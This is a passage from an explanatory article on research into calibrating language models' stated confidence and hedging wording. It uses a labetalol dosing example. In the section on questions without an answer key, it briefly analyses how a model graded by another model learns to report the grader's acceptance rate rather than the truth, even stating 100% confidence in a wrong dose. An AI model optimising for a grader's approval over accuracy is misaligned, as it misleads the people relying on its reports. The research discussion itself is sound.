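Wu and colleagues also tried the more direct approach of putting a confidence threshold in each prompt and basing the penalty for wrong answers on it, as Kalai and colleagues suggest for benchmarks. It worked badly. The trained model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, refused about as often at one threshold as at another. It declined to answer some questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers at the strictest setting. This suggests that developers will find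 it easier to train a model to state how likely it is to be right and apply the threshold afterward. The experiment was preliminary and used a small model, so it doesn't show that the penalty rule is a poor way to grade models.

### Results on questions with known answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from many questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. Ordinary training produced a model with 63.0% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same ECE and AUROC. RLCR produced a model with similar accuracy, 62.1%, but cut the ECE to 0.03 and raised the AUROC to 0.69.

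On the same HotpotQA questions, however, the token probabilities of the ordinarily trained model's answers ranked right answers above wrong ones better than RLCR's stated confidence did. Their AUROC was 0.72, though their ECE was 0.36. RLCR's benefit on HotpotQA was therefore mostly that its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. In mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training. A separate classifier that judged the ordinary model's answers matched RLCR on ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), but it takes more computation to run because it requires a second large model.

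Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not from having the model analyze its uncertainty. Asking the ordinarily trained model to do this analysis before giving a number lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward to train Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 0.345 to 0.358. The average stated confidence dropped from 87% to 40%, much closer to how often the model was right. In a second test, on 2,500 questions from five datasets, ECE fell less, from 0.408 to 0.119. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell more sharply, from 89% to 4%.

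Guo and colleagues also compared rewards with constructed targets. Both methods made confident errors much rarer. Fine-tuning on targets lowered exact-match accuracy from 24.5% to about 21% or 22% and left expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.2, while training with rewards raised accuracy to 27.4% and lowered ECE to 0.036. Steyvers and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy from their targets, so the loss may depend on how researchers build the targets.

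Discrimination also improved when Wu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, the model's AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.90, while ordinary training reached only 0.79. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, solved 68% of the problems against the small model's 40%, but GPT-5's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.71. The comparison favors the small model, which was trained to state its confidence, while GPT-5 was only prompted to. Still, it shows that a model can be good at a subject without being good at spotting its own errors in it.

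### Confidence in parts of an answer

The labetalol patient cannot tell from a single percentage whether to doubt the starting dose, the maintenance dose or the advice about side effects. The same percentage also means something different for a long reply than for a short one. If a reply makes 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 82%.

Wu and colleagues trained their model to split a solution into steps and give each one a confidence and a short reason. They had labels only for the final answer, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number before computing the reward. Multiplying them allows the model to be overconfident about every step. For example, ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong solution, even though the model gave every step a high confidence. If the lowest step confidence is used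 instead, the model has to give at least one step 11% to get the same result, so it has to identify the weakest step.

GPT-5 then judged each step of the BeyondAIME solutions. The step confidences had an AUROC of 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with multiplication and 0.79 after training with the minimum. They still matched the true error rates poorly, with a smoothed version of ECE at 0.26 for the minimum. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.13, mainly because 89% of its steps were right and it stated high confidence for nearly every step. The small model's confidences would be more useful for flagging errors, even though the larger model's look better calibrated.

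A model can also show where its doubt lies by writing a marker in the middle of its reasoning. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. On average over several sets of factual questions, the trained model wrote the marker in about 82% of its wrong answers and 36% of its right ones.

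Those rates look good for a model that is wrong 71% of the time, since 85% of its markers appear in wrong answers. They would make a poor flag for a more accurate assistant. If only 10% of answers were wrong, by the first section's formula, about one marker in five would appear in a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues mainly use the marker to trigger a software search for evidence before the model answers again. A false alarm then uses a little computing and requires no effort from the user.

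### Keeping confidence from interfering with answers

In the table of updates above, a wrong attempt with 30% stated confidence gets a small positive signal. The signal reinforces the whole attempt, including the faulty reasoning. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that training reasoning and confidence with the same signal reduces accuracy. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, an update that makes right answers more likely also raises average confidence. An overconfident model needs its confidence lowered, so improving its accuracy and correcting its confidence require opposite changes to its weights.

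This is consistent with the proof by Damani and colleagues that the best possible policy is both accurate and calibrated, because Ma and colleagues describe the steps by which a model reaches that policy.

DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) gives each attempt two rewards. The reward for correctness applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for confidence applies only to the tokens that state the confidence. RLCR compares the stated confidence with a single outcome, right or wrong, which is a noisy guide to a probability. DCPO's target mixes that outcome with the share of the group's attempts that were right. If two of eight attempts succeed and the two parts count equally, the target is 0.625 for a right attempt and 0.125 for a wrong one.

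Ma and colleagues tested DCPO on Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over five sets of mathematics problems. ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128, and accuracy reached 60.8%. RLCR reached an ECE of 0.139 with 56.5% accuracy. When the researchers kept DCPO's targets but let both rewards affect all the tokens, accuracy dropped to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

Other researchers' tests do not settle whether RLCR reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues' most striking result is from the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high school students, where ordinary training reached 40.0% and RLCR 32.8%. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gap amounts to about two problems. Fan and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, got 70.6% with ordinary training, 68.2% with RLCR and 72.2% with DCPO, but DCPO was worse calibrated than RLCR, with an ECE of 0.217 against 0.159. *On the Pitfalls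 of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that RLCR was slightly more accurate than ordinary training. Any loss of accuracy is probably small, and these rankings are too unstable to choose a method by.

Another weakness of DCPO is that its reward penalizes the plain gap between confidence and target instead of the squared gap. Suppose the model is right on 60% of attempts at a question and cannot tell the good attempts from the bad. With an even mix, the targets are 0.8 for right attempts and 0.3 for wrong ones. Stating 0.8 gives the smallest average gap because most attempts are right. With a squared gap, the best confidence to state would be the average of the targets, which is 0.6. Ma and colleagues' proof that the stated confidence settles at the true rate assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and the plain gap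 isn't one.

### The pull of a few stock values

Training changes which percentages a model states most often, but the model often still uses only a few. The Llama model that Guo and colleagues trained used seven different values, and a Qwen model trained the same way used eight. In a check on 500 questions, the Llama model never stated a confidence from 30% up to 50%. On the 182 questions where it stated about 60%, it was right 38% of the time. A patient who sees "60%" beside a dose suggested by such a model would think the dose is probably right, when it is more likely to be wrong.

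Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how models state confidence before this training begins. They sampled ten responses per question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers got the same few high values as right ones. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes. If a model writes "30%" once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of including it.

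Their analysis makes this exact. The push that training gives to a particular confidence value is:

probability of stating the value × (its average reward − the average reward of all values)

Training is slower to start correcting a model that rarely states the right confidence. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time, but says it is 95% likely to be right in 99 attempts out of 100 and 30% likely in the other one. Stating 30% earns a much higher reward, but training pushes the model toward it about 25 times more weakly than if the model stated the two values equally often.

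When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model mostly stated a few confidence values, and training changed how often it used each one until its average confidence matched its accuracy. Its confidence also varied too little with difficulty. On a hard set of mathematics problems, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

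Their remedy, CalibSFT, applies the older approach of constructed targets in a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the question's success rate. Because 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, they then select equal numbers of responses for every target value, so that the model trains on the whole range. The model learns confidence from all the selected responses but reasoning only from the right ones. Adding this stage to five reinforcement learning methods improved average calibration and discrimination with every method, and accuracy did not fall. With RLCR, average ECE on eight mathematics sets fell from 0.145 to 0.086.

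Fan and colleagues avoid written numbers altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. At the place where the number would go, software reads the probability of each and computes:

confidence = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)]

The result can take any value between 0 and 1, and it can be trained more directly. When a model samples "90%" as text, the training algorithm gets only the reward for that choice. With CREDO, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the confidence, then adjust the weights to reduce the squared error. The model doesn't have to sample a value before training can move the confidence toward it.

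The finer scale helps when a product shows only the answers with the highest stated confidence. When Fan and colleagues kept the most confident 80% of answers to mathematics problems, 96% of them were right with CREDO and 91% with RLCR. CREDO offered 372 possible cutoffs, against 15 for RLCR. On programming tasks, DCPO gave half of all answers the same top confidence value, so no cutoff could separate the better answers within that half.

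Part of the benefit is available without new training. Fan and colleagues took models that write their confidence as a number and replaced the sampled number with the average of the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. AUROC rose in every case, including from 0.64 to 0.77 for the untrained model in mathematics. ECE did not improve nearly as much, so the numbers still need correcting before a user sees them. Both techniques require access to the model's probabilities, so the developer's software would have to display the figure.

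### Whether the skill carries over to new subjects

A developer cannot train on every subject users ask about, so the table gives ECE before and after training, first for tests on the training subject and then for tests on other subjects. Wu and colleagues use the smoothed version of ECE, so their row is not strictly comparable with the rest.

| Training | Same subject | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
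| RLCR on HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| RLCR on mathematics | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 |
| Wu and colleagues, mathematics | 0.63 → 0.18 | 0.82 → 0.46 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR, mathematics | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.18 |

In every row, training also reduces error on other subjects, but the remaining error is at least twice as large as on the training subject. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their model's calibration error on new subjects is often high in absolute terms. On some of these subjects, the model assigned high confidence to several answers that contradict each other.

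The transfer test in the third row was SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, and the small model got only about 6% of them right. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers separately from knowledge, and the rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 partly supports this. But with 6% accuracy, a calibration error of 0.46 means that the model still stated an average confidence of about 50%. A user who relied on that number would expect about half the answers to be right, far more than actually were.

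Methods that do well on the training subject can also transfer badly. Wu and colleagues used the critic, a second network that predicts the reward during training, as a source of confidence. Its calibration error on BeyondAIME was 0.06, the lowest of anything they tested, but on SimpleQA it was 0.67, clearly worse than that of the stated confidence. CREDO did better in a milder test. Trained on programming and not adjusted further, it had an ECE of 0.12 in mathematics, against 0.17 for RLCR and 0.34 for ordinary training. However, mathematics and programming have a lot in common, and neither is much like medicine.

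Steyvers and colleagues come closest to testing models on the subjects that worry lay users. They trained models on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia, then tested them on medical and legal questions and on common misconceptions. Calibration and discrimination improved on the new subjects too, though less than on the training subjects. Models trained to state their chance of being right as a percentage did not reliably get better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and training on the choice did not reliably improve the percentages. Only training on both tasks improved both. This suggests that the models had learned something narrow rather than a general ability to estimate their own accuracy, which should have helped with both tasks.

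A model's stated confidence can be miscalibrated when the difficulty of the questions changes, even if the subject stays the same. TriviaQA was the easiest of the five datasets in Guo and colleagues' test. The trained model got 68% of its questions right, but its average confidence was only about 48%. Training had made an overconfident model underconfident, and its ECE hardly improved, from 0.242 to 0.211. Everyday requests to an assistant are easier still, and researchers mostly train on questions hard enough to produce plenty of errors. A model trained this way might express needless doubt about ordinary answers, which would add to the false alarms.

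### Questions without an answer key

All of these rewards depend on a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the labetalol question, a developer could check the answer against the dose on the drug's label, and could write thousands of similar questions. Many questions from lay users can't be scored this way, such as when a patient asks whether to worry about feeling dizzy after the first tablet. A good reply mixes facts, judgments about risk, and advice that depends on details the patient has not mentioned, so software can't check it against an answer key.

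Developers could have another model grade such replies. The model in training would then learn to state the probability that the grader accepts its answer, rather than the probability that the answer is right. Suppose that 60% of its answers are right, and that the grader accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The model earns the most reward by stating a confidence of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.65, which is tolerably close to 60%. The error is larger when the grader and the model make the same mistake. If both have learned the 500 mg dose from the same bad source, the grader accepts it every time, and the model earns the most reward by stating 100% confidence in a wrong answer.

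Fan and colleagues point out that CREDO can learn from graded scores as well as right-or-wrong labels, and they name open-ended tasks as a next step. But a score of 0.7 for a reply is harder to interpret than a 70% chance of being right. A patient would need to know whether it means that seven claims in ten are correct or that the whole reply is mediocre.

More replies can be checked if they are broken into claims. For example, "The usual starting dose is 100 mg twice daily" is right or wrong even in the middle of a long reply about dizziness. Wu and colleagues could train a model's confidence in each step of a mathematics problem without labeling the steps, but only because each problem ended in one checkable answer. A reply about dizziness has no such answer, so someone would have to label its claims one by one.

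The existing tests also make the task easier than it is in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues used medical questions from a benchmark of clinical cases, and each question includes the relevant facts. A patient asking about labetalol may not mention their asthma, which makes the drug dangerous at any dose. The model could then be rightly confident about the usual dose and still give this patient bad advice.

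## Turning confidence into wording a reader can use

A model may have a well-calibrated 60% confidence that a dose is correct, but assistants mostly write in sentences, so the model or the software around it has to express that confidence with a word such as "probably". The patient then roughly estimates from that word how likely the dose is to be correct, and decides whether to check it. Errors can occur both in choosing the word and in interpreting it, so it matters how people read probability words as well as how models use them.

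### What readers take "likely" to mean

AI researchers usually take the numbers they assign to expressions of uncertainty from psychology. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) divide the scale from 0 to 100% among nine expressions, drawing on a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues of how people match words with numbers. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) use consensus values from Wallsten's 1990 human study.

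| Expression | Range after Vogel | Value from Wallsten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost impossible | 10–20% | 5% |
| Unlikely | 20–30% | 15% |
| Possible | 40–55% | 30% |
| Likely | 55–70% | 75% |
| Quite likely | 70–80% | not listed |
| Very likely | 80–90% | not listed |
| Almost certain | not listed | 95% |

The two sets disagree on every expression they share, partly because Eikema and colleagues needed ranges that cover the whole scale without gaps or overlaps. Ordinary speech is less tidy. But a developer who writes "possible" for 50% confidence will still mislead any reader who takes it to mean 30%.

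Consensus figures also hide how much readers differ. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives the example of "I believe the answer is apple", which could reasonably mean 30% confidence to one reader and 70% to another, so the average of 50% matches neither. If an assistant used the same wording for a medication dose, and both readers would phone a pharmacist about any dose they thought more likely wrong than right, only the first would call.

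*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore represents the meaning of a hedge as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. Its software adjusts the hedges after the model writes its answer, so the model needs no retraining. But the adjusted wording can be no better than the confidence estimate behind it, and the most robust estimate in the tests required asking the model the same question many times.

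### Giving each claim its own confidence

A model may be sure of some claims in a reply about labetalol and unsure of others. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) estimates the model's confidence in each claim in four steps.

1. A language model splits the reply into claims, such as "the usual starting dose is 100 mg twice daily".
2. The assistant answers the same request another 20 times.
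3. A language model compares each claim with each new reply and judges whether the reply supports it, conflicts with it or leaves it open.
4. Software counts these judgments as 1, 0 and 0.5, and takes their average as the confidence.

Small choices in this procedure change the words a reader sees. Suppose that 12 of the 20 new replies support the 100 mg dose, four conflict with it and four don't mention a starting dose. The confidence is then (12 + 4 × 0.5)/20, or 70%. Eikema and colleagues subtract only the share of contradictions, which would give 1 − 4/20, or 80%. In their table, 70% is "likely" and 80% is "quite likely".

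A display could instead highlight the words to which the model gave a low probability as it wrote the reply, which would take much less computation. But alternative wordings split the probability here too, so the highlights often mark phrasing instead of facts. After "The usual", a model might give 45% to "starting" and 40% to "initial". Both lead to the same dose, but the display would highlight whichever word the model picked. If the model then gives 95% to "500", which is wrong, the display leaves the number unmarked, and the patient gets no warning about the dose.

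Comparing whole claims avoids false alarms about phrasing, because "starting dose of 100 mg" and "initial dose of 100 mg" count as agreement. But it has the same limits as repeated sampling and can require a lot of computing. With ten claims and 20 new replies, the software has to make 200 comparisons.

Wu and colleagues considered replacing low-confidence claims with "I don't know", but the steps of a solution depend on each other, and the result often stopped making sense. They propose showing the complete answer with the doubtful claims highlighted. To test this, they measured how much the ratio of right to wrong claims improved, on a logarithmic scale, when they excluded the highlighted claims. Their small model gained 0.183 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.019. The small model gained 0.806 when it could withhold whole answers instead, so picking out bad claims within an answer was much harder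 than picking out bad answers.

### One paragraph, hedged three ways

Suppose an assistant is sure that labetalol treats high blood pressure and that too much of it is dangerous, but gives the wrong starting dose of 500 mg in only half of its attempts. It could write any of these paragraphs:

- Unhedged: "Labetalol is a drug for high blood pressure. The usual starting dose is 500 mg twice daily. Taking too much can make your blood pressure drop too far."
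- Hedged throughout: "Labetalol may be a drug for high blood pressure. The usual starting dose may be 500 mg twice daily. Taking too much may possibly make your blood pressure drop too far."
- Hedged on the doubtful claim: "Labetalol is a drug for high blood pressure. The usual starting dose may be 500 mg twice daily, but I'm not sure of that figure, so check the dosage section of the label. Taking too much can make your blood pressure drop too far."

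Only the last version directs the patient to the error. The unhedged version gives no reason to check the dose. The version with hedges throughout gives no more reason to check the dose than to check what the drug is for, and a patient who sees hedges throughout every reply will probably learn to skip them.

Researchers call the last version faithful, which means that each hedge matches the model's own uncertainty. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define this in terms of what the model would do if someone asked again. "I am confident" should mean that it would probably give the same answer, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. Liu and colleagues score a reply as follows:

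faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is how certain the wording sounds, from 0 to 1, usually as rated by a language model. If a plain statement counts as 1 and "may" as 0.5, the last version scores 1. The unhedged version is off by 0.5 on one of the three claims and scores 0.83. The version with hedges throughout is off by 0.5 on two claims and scores 0.67. The patient might rank the two imperfect versions differently, because the formula gives the dose no more weight than the background facts.

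Faithful wording can still be wrong. If the model gave 500 mg every time, its confidence would be 1 and the unhedged paragraph would be perfectly faithful, even if that dose were wrong. Yona and colleagues accept such errors as honest mistakes, which only better knowledge can remove. They argue that faithfulness is a more achievable goal than flagging every error, because the model has to detect its own uncertainty but doesn't have to know the truth.

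They also argue that hedging wastes less than abstaining. In their simulation, a model is wrong 25% of the time and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate to 5% would also withhold 52% of the right ones. Hedging the doubtful answers instead would let readers see them, but more than half of the right answers would then carry a false alarm.

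A hedge can also show why the model is unsure, which a single confidence figure can't do. Yona and colleagues contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". The labetalol patient would need to respond to the first by giving the assistant more information and to the second by opening the label.

### How closely models match their words to their confidence

To score a model on a whole dataset, researchers sort its replies into ten bands by confidence and give each band equal weight. Otherwise, a model that is confident about nearly everything would score close to 1 without ever hedging. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 on every claim, so its score on each claim equals its confidence in that claim. With equal weights, those scores average 0.5. Hedging at random also gives about 0.5.

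In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often wrote no hedges at all. Asking them to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, and the wording of the request made little difference. Even with the best of these simple prompts for each dataset, no model averaged above 0.62.

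The researchers then had a language model write longer prompts instructing the assistant to reflect on its confidence and express it in its answer. These prompts raised faithfulness by up to 61%. People preferred the resulting replies to those from a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time.

Methods that make a model's confidence match its accuracy don't necessarily make its wording faithful. When Liu and colleagues added two such methods to a simple hedging prompt, faithfulness scores fell from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29. One of the methods estimates uncertainty from word probabilities, giving less weight to irrelevant words.

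Newer models do somewhat better. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the special prompts from *MetaFaith* and a revised version of the score. Both developers have since released stronger models, which may hedge better.

A model's hedges could still be useful if their meanings were unusual but consistent. If an assistant's "perhaps" always meant 80%, a developer could translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They averaged each model's confidence across sentences containing a given hedge, then used that average to predict its confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by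 11 percentage points on the same kind of task and by 26 points on other tasks. Translations based on trivia questions would therefore be inaccurate for medical answers.

The models were more consistent about whether to hedge than about which hedge to use. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by confidence, counting "no hedge" as one of them, and compared the rankings across tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was 0.86, but it fell to 0.39 when they left out unhedged sentences. Readers can learn something from whether such a model hedges, but shouldn't read much into its choice between "probably" and "I think".

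### Teaching a model to hedge

To create training examples, Eikema and colleagues sample ten answers to a question from a model and measure how much each answer agrees with the others. Software looks up the hedging expression for that level of agreement in their table, another model adds it to the answer, and they fine-tune the original model on the results. The trained model can then hedge without sampling several answers. The method needs no answer key, because the hedge depends only on agreement between samples.

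Training raised the faithfulness score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78. The untrained model scored only 0.58 when asked to express uncertainty. After training, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Faithfulness was lower, at 0.73, when the hedge was a separate sentence at the end instead of part of the answer itself.

Some of the trained model's sentences would confuse a lay user. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. According to the table, this is a faithful way to offer a guess with 20 to 30% confidence. But most people would read it as a denial, or wonder why the assistant brought up Elsley. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong" would express the same confidence and make clear that Elsley is the model's answer.

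RLMF, a 2026 method by Liu and colleagues, handles confidence and wording in separate steps. Reinforcement learning first trains a model to write a confidence number after each sentence, rewarding it mainly when the number matches how consistently the model makes the same claim across samples. A second model then replaces the numbers with hedges that suit the audience. A developer can therefore adapt the wording for patients or pharmacists without retraining the first model.

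During training, the model also predicts what share of its confidence numbers are faithful. If an attempt is more faithful than average, the software multiplies the faithfulness part of its update by 1 + Z, where:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Suppose three of four sentences have faithful confidence numbers, so the actual share is 0.75. A predicted share of 0.95 gives a multiplier of 1.96, while a prediction of 0.15 gives 1.64. The model therefore learns most from attempts in which its confidence numbers were faithful and it predicted this accurately.

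After training on 2,000 trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.82 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 across ten datasets when they hedged in words, and neither lost accuracy. Without the multiplier, the score for Llama's numerical confidence fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.77, but Qwen's fell from 0.83 to 0.51. In the same tests, Eikema and colleagues' method averaged 0.66 on Llama and 0.67 on Qwen, so its gains carried over less well to unfamiliar tasks.

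### Rewarding text that lets a reader forecast well

Faithful wording depends on fixed assumptions about how certain each phrase sounds. Band and colleagues instead include a reader in the training loop. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

The researchers first taught their model, Llama 2 7B, to write confidence statements. For each of 10,000 requests, they sampled eight paragraphs and had Anthropic's Claude 2 merge them into one. If most of the eight named the same author, for instance, the merged paragraph would name that author with high confidence. They fine-tuned the model on these merged paragraphs before it entered the following loop.

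1. Software picks a trivia question with a known answer and turns it into a request for a paragraph. One example concerns a novel whose young hero conceals himself in an apple barrel at sea.
2. The model writes the paragraph, including how confident it is in its claims.
3. A simulated reader lists the answers that the paragraph offers and gives each a probability. It consists of two models trained to imitate Claude's readings.
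4. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer, in this case *Treasure Island*.
5. The training algorithm makes paragraphs with higher rewards more likely.

A paragraph that leads the reader to assign *Treasure Island* a probability of 60% gets a reward of ln 0.6, or −0.51, while one that leads the reader to assign it 5% gets −3.0. The model can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with no confidence, as it could under some of the scoring rules in the previous section, because the reader would then assign 0% to the true answer. The software would treat that as 0.01%, for a reward of −9.2.

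Band and colleagues tested the result with crowdworkers on 1,008 trivia questions. The workers read a paragraph, ignored anything they already knew, and reported the most probable answer and its probability. The comparison model had been rewarded only for correct facts.

| Model | Accuracy of readers' top answer | Readers' ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded for correct facts | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Fine-tuned on merged paragraphs | 57.4% | 0.163 |
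| Then trained with the simulated reader | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Readers treated the comparison model's paragraphs as certain, although those paragraphs led them to the wrong answer two times in five. With the linguistically calibrated model, readers were right about as often but had a much better idea of when they might be wrong. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on merged paragraphs, before the simulated reader was used.

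The training carried over only partly to medicine. On biomedical questions, the average gap between a simulated reader's confidence and accuracy (expected calibration error, or ECE) was 0.342 with the calibrated model and 0.620 with the comparison model. A 34-point gap would still be dangerous for someone choosing a dose.

Band and colleagues also tested the model on short biographies, which it had not been trained to write. Its biography of the engineer Rory Byrne gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and expressed uncertainty about whether he came from Ireland or Scotland. Across all the biographies, 47% of the model's claims were correct, compared with 40% for the comparison model. Part of this gain came from an earlier stage, fine-tuning alone, and the researchers attribute that part to the model making less precise claims. Vague claims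 are easier to get right, but "a low dose twice a day" would be little use to the patient.

### Rewarding answers that a listener accepts or rejects correctly

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) ask a simulated listener for a decision, rather than asking the reader for a probability as Band and colleagues do.

1. A speaker model writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and expresses its confidence in words.
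2. Software deletes the actual answer from each reply, so that the listener has to judge the phrasing and can't use its own knowledge.
3. The listener, another language model, gives a probability of accepting the reply. Anything above 0.66, the middle value in the training data, counts as acceptance.
4. Software compares the listener's decision with the answer key and ranks the replies to each question. A right answer that the listener accepts ranks equally with a wrong one that it rejects. Rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst of all.
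5. Fine-tuning makes the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

The method can teach tone and level of detail as well as explicit hedges, because anything in the phrasing may sway the listener.

Five crowdworkers then judged Mistral-7B's answers to 100 trivia questions, from before and after training, in a task presented as a game with a teammate. The researchers excluded questions whose answers a worker already knew. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

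| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Right answers rejected | 6 of 37 (16%) | 7 of 37 (19%) |

Overreliance fell by almost half and underreliance barely changed, which is what a good error flag should achieve. The test was small, though, and hedges may not explain the whole effect. The trained model also said "I don't know" more often, which may have reduced overreliance because workers can't accept an answer the model doesn't give. No training example had shown it abstaining, yet its abstention rate rose from under 1% to 25% in a separate automatic test.

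The training also made the model more forceful when it was sure. When asked what month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that people may find this tone rude. The tone could also do harm when the model is sure of something false, since a patient would find a wrong dose harder to question if the assistant called it obvious.

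### When the simulated reader isn't like the patient

Reader-based training fits the model's wording to the reader used in training. If the simulated reader takes "likely" to mean 75%, the model learns to write "likely" when its confidence is 75%. A patient who takes the word to mean 60% will then be 15 points too doubtful every time, while one who takes it to mean more than 75% will be too trusting. The reward won't reflect either error because it is based on the simulated reader's interpretation.

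Band and colleagues used Claude to simulate a reader and measured how well its judgments of the confidence expressed in a text matched people's. For paragraphs from the fully trained model, Claude's judgments had a correlation of 0.63 with people's, while people's judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. For the comparison model's unhedged paragraphs, the correlation between Claude and people was 0.99. Claude was therefore a good stand-in for human readers when the text was unhedged, but a much weaker one when it expressed doubt.

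Even these figures probably overstate how well a simulated reader would match lay users. Band and colleagues sent a sample task to 117 crowdworkers, gave the 32 who answered as expected an hour-long test, and hired the best 15. They told the workers to read the text literally. They later dropped five workers whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply, along with their answers. This may have weeded out careless work, but it also removed the people who read least like Claude. Many of the model's confidence statements were also percentages, which leave less room for disagreement than words do.

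Both methods also tried to stop the simulated readers from using background knowledge, and neither gave them anything to lose. A half-remembered dose from an earlier prescription, or wanting a quick answer before the pharmacy closes, can affect a real patient's decision.

The later methods by Eikema and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues train without a listener, so they don't risk fitting the text to an unrealistic one, but their hedges still rest on assumptions about what words mean to people. Liu and colleagues asked people to compare hedged text from their method, RLMF, with text from the earlier fine-tuning method. People preferred the RLMF text 95% to 98% of the time for diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. Those ratings show that people liked the wording. The LACIE test had only five workers, but it comes closer to what matters for the labetalol patient because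 it recorded which wrong answers people accepted.

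## Having the model criticise or confess its own answer

A hedge has to be right at the moment the model writes the answer. A developer can instead let the model finish and then have it look at the answer again. Suppose an assistant has just told the patient to start labetalol at 500 mg twice daily. Developers have tried three ways of using a second look:

- Silent revision: the model rereads its draft, looks for mistakes and rewrites it. The patient sees only the final version.
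- Self-critique: the model writes comments on the finished answer, such as "This starting dose looks too high", and the patient can read them next to the answer.
- Confession: after the answer, a separate request asks the model to report where the answer falls short. In training, the report earns a reward only for being honest.

Silent revision gives the patient no warning, whether or not it works, so it isn't an error flag. If the review misses the error, the model still tells the patient 500 mg, as confidently as before. But all three methods need a model that can tell a wrong answer from a right one by rereading it, and much of the evidence on that ability comes from studies of revision.

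### Why a second look often misses the error

In the usual revision procedure, the model writes a draft, lists the draft's problems when prompted, and rewrites it to fix them. Software can repeat the listing and rewriting until the model lists no more problems.

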